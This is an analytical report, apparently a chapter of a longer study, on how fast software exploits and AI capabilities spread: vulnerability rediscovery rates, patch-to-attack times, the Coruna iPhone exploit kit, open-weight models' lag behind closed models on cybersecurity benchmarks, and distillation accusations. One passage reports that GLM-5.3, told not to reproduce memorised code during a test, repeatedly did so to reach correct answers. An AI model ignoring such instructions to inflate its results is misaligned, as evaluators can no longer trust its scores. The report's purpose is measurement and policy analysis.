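Herr and colleagues got a higher figure with a different method. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, which in practice had to happen before the developer released a patch. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was 3.5%, but its records are incomplete and don't even list Heartbleed as a double discovery.

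These figures come from a revised version of the study. Herr and colleagues had first counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system generated by itself, and removing them lowered the rate for Chrome by about three percentage points. They had also suggested that rediscovery of the American government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, but they dropped this calculation from the revision because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws it holds.

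A small difference in the yearly rate becomes a large one over time. If the chance of rediscovery is p each year and never changes, then

chance of rediscovery within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, the chance that they find it within five years is about 25% (1 − 0.943⁵). At 15% a year, a round figure within the range Herr and colleagues found, the five-year chance is 56%.

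| Yearly rate | Rediscovered within 5 years | Rediscovered within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, overall) | 49% | 74% |
| 15% (round figure) | 56% | 80% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 71% | 92% |

An agency that keeps 100 flaws secret for five years should therefore expect others to find about 25 of them based on RAND's figure, or about 56 at the higher rate.

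The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND wanted a sample like the arsenal of a sophisticated state, which would choose flaws for their usefulness in operations. Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that someone had reported, whether or not an attacker could easily use it. Fewer people probably rediscover flaws that are hard to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, are consistent with this, though Bugcrowd sorts flaws by severity, not difficulty. Its researchers reported duplicates for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next category.

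The studies also counted different discoverers. RAND compared one private collection with what became public. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, even if one was the developer's own staff or testing system. Neither method can detect a spy agency or criminal who finds a flaw and tells nobody, so both may understate the risk.

RAND's estimate rests on less evidence. RAND had accurate dates for only 61% of its flaws, or about nine flaws for each year of the study, and it hasn't released its data, so outsiders can't check them. Herr and colleagues published theirs, but their method is less suited to estimating what happens over several years. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This could be because people using similar tools find the easy flaws at about the same time. If so, the remaining flaws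 are harder to find and 56% is too high. It could also be because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, in which case the true rate may be higher.

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon's joint presentation of the two studies, warned that the rediscovery rate can vary considerably with the length of time examined. RAND's own results show a similar problem. If flaws became public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13.5% of them each year, more than twice the 5.7% RAND gives for rediscovery. Either many flaws became public in ways RAND didn't count as rediscovery, or the yearly rate isn't constant. An agency estimating how long its secret flaws will last should therefore plan for yearly losses above 5.7%.

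### From patch to attack

Most people who rediscover a flaw and report it are trying to get it fixed. In cryptography, a researcher who publishes an attack gives it to everyone, whereas a software developer usually learns of a flaw first and releases a patch before the details are public. But attackers can then study the patch to find the flaw and exploit it against people who haven't updated.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks time-to-exploit, the average number of days between a patch and the first known attack, for flaws that attackers did use. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's latest annual review, gives an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. The figures for 2018 and 2024 come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Those in between come from *The find-fix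 asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal website that compiled them from Mandiant's and Google's publications.

| Period | Average days from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

The fall is too large to dismiss, but the average doesn't only measure how fast attackers exploit patched flaws, because it combines zero-days with N-days. Suppose attackers use two flaws 24 days before their patches and two others ten days after. The average is −7, although defenders had ten days to deal with half of the flaws. The figure could have fallen because attackers respond to patches faster, because they use more zero-days, or because investigators have become better at spotting early attacks.

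For an N-day, the time from patch to attack is close to a use lag, because outsiders often first learn of the flaw from the patch. A zero-day attack happens before the patch, so it shows only that someone with a private lead is using that lead. Many flaws are attacked both before and after a patch. In 2025, at least two groups attacked vulnerabilities in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more did so after Microsoft released patches in late July. One group used the flaws to install ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

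Defenders haven't sped up to match. Companies take roughly 48 to 76 days on average to fix serious flaws in their web applications, according to figures from the security firm Edgescan that xm4ch1ne collected, and that range has hardly changed in years. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released, when hundreds of thousands of computers were still vulnerable.

### Spyware vendors and second-hand exploits

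Some governments buy phone exploits from commercial spyware vendors, which gives them a capability they could not have built themselves, or not as quickly. The vendors choose their customers, so a sale doesn't make the tool generally available. But each additional customer may lose the tool or pass it on.

An iPhone exploit kit called Coruna reached at least three groups within a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits, combined into five complete ways of taking over iPhones running iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites the group had broken into. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on a large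 number of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites.

Russian spies therefore had the kit about four to six months after Google first saw it, and criminals had it within about ten months. The real lags are probably longer, since the kit included exploits for phone software from 2019 and the vendor may have had parts of it for years. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. On 18 March 2026, two weeks after its Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on DarkSword, a second set of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

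Apple had patched all the flaws Coruna exploits before Google saw anyone using the kit, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). It had fixed one of them in January 2024, thirteen months before the first capture. Owners of zero-days may be more willing to sell them once a patch has made them less valuable, which would explain why the kit spread when it did, but Google's evidence can't confirm this. The old exploits were still dangerous enough that the US government ordered federal agencies in March 2026 to patch three of the flaws.

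None of these groups had to repeat the vendor's research. Coruna's developers had also written extensive notes in the code, which would have helped a new owner use and modify it. The criminals used and modified it carelessly. They once put the developers' test version online by mistake, with the exploits' internal names still in it, which is how Google learned the kit's name.

### A tool and an operation

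An exploit gets an attacker into a computer, but the attacker still has to choose targets, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and make use of the access. The later users of Coruna had to do all this themselves. The suspected Russian group broke into Ukrainian websites and served the kit only to selected iPhone users in one area. The criminals wanted as many victims as possible, so they built their own websites and persuaded people to visit them on an iPhone. They also used a program that searched phones for bank details and for cryptocurrency in 18 apps, and ran servers to collect what it stole.

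Copying the kit gave them none of this, and espionage takes even longer. The NSA had to keep EternalBlue working, choose targets and read what it collected. In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had typically been inside the victim's network for 122 days before anyone noticed. A group that wants to stay hidden for four months needs people who can respond when the victim changes something.

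Many intruders don't need an exploit. Exploits were the most common means of entry that year, but they accounted for only 32% of intrusions. In another 11%, attackers phoned employees and talked them into giving access. A better supply of exploits would make little difference to a group that is already good at getting in by phone.

Criminals can now buy or share much of the rest of an operation. One group breaks in and hands the access to another, which steals the data or demands the ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software as it breaks in. In 2025, 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated began with access from an earlier intrusion, twice the share in 2024.

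## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Like an exploit, a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy once it is public, so how fast an AI capability spreads depends on how soon someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. On general tests, leading open-weight models have mostly matched closed models released two to six months earlier. On cybersecurity tests, most estimates of the lag for 2026 are between four and seven months. Hardly anyone has measured the lag in biology.

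The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) did this for releases since 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
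|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag shows no steady trend across these five releases. DeepSeek-R1's lag agrees with the 4.3 months that another analysis found by comparing the model with OpenAI's o1-preview.

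Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in 2024 and at an average of three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026) raised Epoch AI's average to four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and described the gap as slightly larger than before. Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes in method. Llama 3.1 405B was a leading open model that year, and Raschka puts that model's lag at only 71 days.

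### Lag at release and lag today

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. On both dates Raschka compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same score at the start of September. The lag grew because no better open model appeared in those 29 days.

The 64-day figure is an access lag, the time outsiders waited for a model this capable that no company controls, and it will not change. The 93-day figure is how old the best openly available ability was on one particular date. It grows daily until somebody releases a stronger open model, and then it drops.

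The average lag depends on whether an analyst measures it only when leading open models are released or every day. If every leading open model is L days behind the frontier at release, and a new one appears every G days, the lag rises from L to L + G between releases and averages L + G/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leading open model every 60 days, the average is 94 days. One analyst could therefore report two months and another three for the same sequence of models.

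The lag also depends heavily on who releases their weights. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. If only American companies had released weights, the lag that day would have been nearly twice as long as it was.

### Eight points or four months

Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 gives a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its index, the ECI. These two figures don't seem to fit together. In the scores published with the estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 142 points in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 in April 2026, which is a gain of about 15 points a year. At that speed 8 points take

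8 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months.

Both figures can be right because the closed frontier moves in steps. Suppose the best closed model scores 140 in January and a new one scores 150 in September, a rate of 15 points a year. An open model then scores 142 the following January. It is 8 points behind, and dividing that gap by the yearly rate gives a lag of about 6.4 months. But the first closed model to reach 142 was the September one, so the open model reached that level only four months later. The division gives a longer lag because it assumes that the closed frontier rises steadily.

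Because the frontier rises in steps, a tiny difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.00, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point more, it would have passed GPT-5 and apparently been matched with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, for a lag of less than five months. Epoch's margin of error for GLM-5.1 runs from about 148 to 157, so a difference of a tenth of a point isn't meaningful.

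The same calculation gives at least 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 and at least 5 for Kimi K2.6, two other leading open models of early 2026. These lags are all longer than Epoch's average of four months. Epoch may match models less strictly, for example by counting scores within the margin of error as equal, or it may have used slightly different scores when it made the estimate. Five or six months would be as fair a summary of these scores as four.

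### Other reasons for different answers

The estimated lag depends on the choice of test as well as the method of calculation. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions only the evaluator has. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. If open-weight developers do this more than others, public tests understate their models' lag. But the results may also differ because private tests measure different skills. AISI, for instance, uses its own cybersecurity tasks and found a lag of only 4 or 5 months on the short ones.

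Luck can instead make the estimated lag too long. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score well on the test. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed group more chances of a lucky result. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this favours closed models, because it makes the date they crossed the threshold too early.

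A third problem arises when models get close to the highest possible score on a test. The best models' scores bunch together there, so an open model needs to gain only a point or two to match a recent closed one. The ECI reduces this problem with a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability. A chart based on an Artificial Analysis index had shown the lag collapsing in recent months. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart using the ECI, and the result was noticeably different. It suggests that the original probably had no such statistical correction.

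CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, uses a similar method for cybersecurity. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If the lower-scoring model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are even, so the higher-scoring model has odds of ten to one and would solve about 91% of them.

Closed models that the public can't use are harder to account for. Raschka counts only publicly available models, and warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His 95-day lag for Kimi K3 starts around 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anthropic had announced the restricted Mythos Preview 16 days earlier. If Mythos Preview could already match Kimi K3's score then, the lag was about 111 days.

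### Cybersecurity

A model can be close to the frontier in general but much further behind at hacking, as Kimi K3 is. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A full success is an exploit that can run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 had no full successes, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 out of 41.

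AISI bases its estimates of the cybersecurity lag on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones meant for experts with at least ten years' experience. The second is a group of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

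GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at cybersecurity, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months understates V4-Pro's lag on The Last Ones.

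The lag also seems longer on multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In separate assessments, closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios weren't identical, so the scores can't be compared directly. But Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 has only reached the start of that progression, it is more than eight months behind on these attacks, though Irregular didn't give a figure in months.

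CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was further behind the frontier in general ability than in cybersecurity. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | Not named | 6–10 months |
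| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cybersecurity tests | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
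| CAISI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI's cybersecurity tests | Leading American models | About 4 months |
| Barry, using Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 | Many benchmarks, mostly of building exploits | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attacks | None; 3 completed | No estimate |

Another group, Lyptus, put the lag on offensive cybersecurity at 5.7 months, which is within the same range.

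The table provides some evidence that the lag is shrinking, since AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. But the two ranges overlap, and AISI has published few details of the earlier tests. AISI also warned that its result might not hold for later models. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had recorded.

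### Four months or six for GLM-5.3?

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American models, according to The Straits Times. Barry put the same model six to seven months behind.

The two estimates rest on different tests. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index combined about fifteen benchmarks when Epoch described it, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. CAISI normally combines tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. If a model is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, an index made up mostly of exploit-building tests will place it further behind the frontier than a broader index would. GLM-5.3 is such a model, judging by Z.ai's own results in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a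 later model than Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5's 78.0%.

The same was true of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In July, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Claude at spotting flaws in code. But GLM-5.2 failed every task on one of Anthropic's tests of building exploits.

The jump in closed models' capabilities in April 2026 may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Z.ai planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Four months before that was late April, just after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and six to seven months before was February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The usual method matches GLM-5.3 with the February models if it scores no higher than they do on one index, but with the April models if it scores even slightly higher on another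 index than every closed model released before April. CAISI's and Barry's estimates could therefore differ by two or three months even if they largely agree on how capable the model is.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

In the best-documented single case, which opened this history, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model.

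If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the weights became public on about 28 August, and GLM-5.3's access lag behind Mythos Preview was about 143 days, or 4.7 months. Its capability lag was at most 129 days, counting from announcement to announcement. Both lags would be longer if counted from Anthropic's first internal version of Mythos Preview, and both assume that GLM-5.3 reached the same level.

The evidence that it did comes mainly from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues, who ran the comparison for the company, concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside its control. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about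 half the time. But the models made many attempts at the same 41 flaws, so the attempts aren't fully independent, and the test could also miss a real difference of several percentage points.

These success rates of 12% and 14% are far below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, but Anthropic and Z.ai appear to have counted different things. Anthropic's figures count only finished exploits, whereas ExploitBench scores can include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the British and American test through such credit, without completing an exploit.

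Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks chosen at random from a private set. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6% (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). A difference of two tasks in a hundred is weak evidence of which model is better. The comparison with older models is more informative, because neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 solved any of these tasks. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 less than 2% of the time. So on this test GLM-5.3 was very probably better than the best closed models of February, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of six to seven months.

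Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and Ahmed notes that it plans to sell shares to the public. Evidence that a free rival is dangerous could win it customers and support for rules against such releases, and also helps justify restricting Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had to concede that a model anyone can download nearly equals one it considered too dangerous to sell. The estimate of about four months from CAISI, which has no product to sell, also agrees with the dates.

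Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in closed models' cybersecurity scores. On that trend, closed developers would not have reached its level until about November 2026. If Anthropic's results are right, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, nearly matched it in August.

Although GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, it was still behind the frontier. Mythos 5, which was much better at building exploits, was already available for comparison when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The 143 days measure the access lag for Mythos Preview's level of ability, not how long Mythos 5's level will take to become public.

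### Answers from memory

Some of these scores may overstate what the models can do, because a model can recall an answer it saw in training. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 for this by inserting flaws into open-source programs and asking the model to find them. Code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, Help Net Security reports.

A model that remembers the original program can look for the line that was changed, and may not need to understand why the new line is dangerous. Memory is much less useful for finding a flaw that has always been in a program, since there is no clean version to compare. Good results on inserted flaws are therefore weak evidence that a model can find previously undiscovered ones.

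In some runs the recalled code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the 80% figure doesn't mean the model would have failed that often without its memory. The rules of that test didn't forbid using recalled code. In a separate test, the researchers explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have counted those runs as successes.

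Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too. If open and closed models benefited equally, their scores would be too high, but the lag between them might still be accurate. However, followers may benefit more, because they are usually tested on the same public test months after the leader. In the meantime, people publish patches and explanations of the flaws the test uses, and these can end up in the follower's training data. That would make the lag look shorter than it is. This could have affected the comparison on ExploitBench, which is public and uses known flaws, even if the models had no internet access during the test.

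Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported, so the model couldn't have remembered or looked up the answers. In one session, according to Kumari, it found several such flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. People guided this work, so it doesn't show what the model can do alone.

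### Biology

None of the evaluations in the table covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity results. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a finding on biology, but it is about how readily the model refuses requests, not how much it could help someone make a dangerous biological agent.

Open-weight models' lag in biology could be shorter or longer than their two-to-six-month lag in general ability, since their cybersecurity results have differed from the general figure in both directions. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on a general index but could not complete a single exploit in a test where the best closed models succeeded about half the time. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than it was overall.

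Benchmark scores would also be harder to interpret in biology than in cybersecurity. An evaluator can test an exploit by running it on a test computer, but a model's advice on growing a virus may be correct and still not help a beginner carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme ran into trouble at this practical stage. To measure how far open models lag in practical help, evaluators would have to run the same laboratory trial with people using an open model and people using earlier closed models.

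## Why do open-weight developers catch up within months?

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and most open-weight developers have far less of it than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. It estimates that OpenAI used eleven times as many to train GPT-5, though it labels that figure speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the ECI.

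A follower can nearly match the leader with fewer resources because training gets cheaper every year and because it can copy the leader's methods or train on the leader's outputs. It may also have stolen secrets or have more chips than outsiders know about.

### Cheaper training

Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such price drops to chips that do more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations. Together, these improvements increase what they call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training compute.

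Rising efficiency has two effects in their model. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first.

Suppose a capability costs $200 million to train today and training efficiency doubles every year. A company that can spend $100 million reaches it in one year, a company with $10 million in a little over four, and a university group with $100,000 in about eleven. But by the time the $10 million company reaches it, the $100 million company can train a model that would have cost $2 billion at the start.

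DeepSeek's models illustrate the performance effect. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used almost the same compute for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 as for DeepSeek-V3.2 that December, but the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 142 to 146.

The model explains why followers keep reaching old levels without overtaking the leader. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving leaders almost nothing to gain. In most of AI, leaders have kept raising their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Higher spending extends the leader's advantage, but followers can still reach levels the leader has already passed.

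### The catch-up arithmetic

A short calculation shows how long that should take. Suppose the leader has k times the follower's compute and both use equally good algorithms. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, the follower's compute is worth gᵗ times as much after t years. The follower reaches the leader's original level when gᵗ = k, so

t = ln k ÷ ln g.

| Yearly efficiency factor (g) | Catch-up time with one tenth of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with one third |
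|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 16x | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

The evidence in Pilz and colleagues' paper supports a rate near 3x a year. AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, which is a 1.4x improvement a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, which is a 2.5x reduction a year. Multiplying the two gives about 3.6x. An older estimate for image recognition, covering 2012 to 2019, gives a reduction of only 1.7x a year, which would lower the total to 2.4x.

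Language models may differ, and the paper notes that few people had studied their efficiency. Its main example is a 2022 claim by the company Mosaic that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, equivalent to a 3.2x improvement per year. All these figures are several years old, and efficiency may be rising much faster now. The three higher rates in the table are assumptions, included to show how much difference a faster rise would make.

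Even if efficiency rises 60x a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs almost seven months to catch up. To catch up in four months, it would need efficiency to rise 1,000x a year (10³, since four months is a third of a year). With a third of the leader's compute, it would still need efficiency to rise 27x a year to catch up in four months.

One real case looks even more extreme than that 27x. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1's training compute at a tenth of a speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, and R1 appeared 4.3 months after o1-preview. To explain this on its own, efficiency would have had to rise about 600x a year.

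That figure is so high partly because it counts from too late a date. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and that most of the compute went into GPT-4o. Counting from then gives DeepSeek eight months and lowers the required rate to 28x, which is still several times higher than any rate measured in the older data.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to how good a model is. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. A follower can therefore match an inefficient leader with less compute than the leader used.

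The formula also assumes that followers get new algorithms as soon as leaders do. Leaders now keep many of theirs secret, which should make followers slower than the table predicts. Cheaper training can therefore explain why followers eventually catch up, but not why they do it within months.

### Copied methods and moving staff

Knowing that a method works makes it easier to reproduce. After DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar one within seven months, before the full details were public. The team's program used perhaps half the compute and scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%. OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect. It was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI heard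 by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

The research firm SemiAnalysis describes the gap between open and closed models as cyclical. A leader finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up.

Leading developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that advances in design and training now spread mainly when employees change companies.

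Staff move in both directions, though, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights, as DeepSeek does. If copying helps both sides equally, it doesn't reduce the advantage of a leader with ten times the compute.

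A follower that knows the method still has to make it work and then train a model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold deficit. Copying probably matters most after a discovery as large as reasoning, when one idea adds far more than a normal year's progress.

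Followers can buy some of the training data and practice tasks they can't copy. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, says leading American companies pay enormous sums for these when they are new, and fast followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A rival can also distill a closed model if it can send that model enough questions. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the rival can have the stronger model write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean up existing data, or grade the weaker model's answers during training.

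American companies made a series of distillation accusations in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. A second report in September accused seven developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

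| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | also accused |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic had earlier put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added.

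On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. The NSA, the FBI and CISA made similar claims about six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, which described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, according to CyberScoop.

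The Chinese embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo on the subject "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Moonshot has denied using distillation to develop its models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

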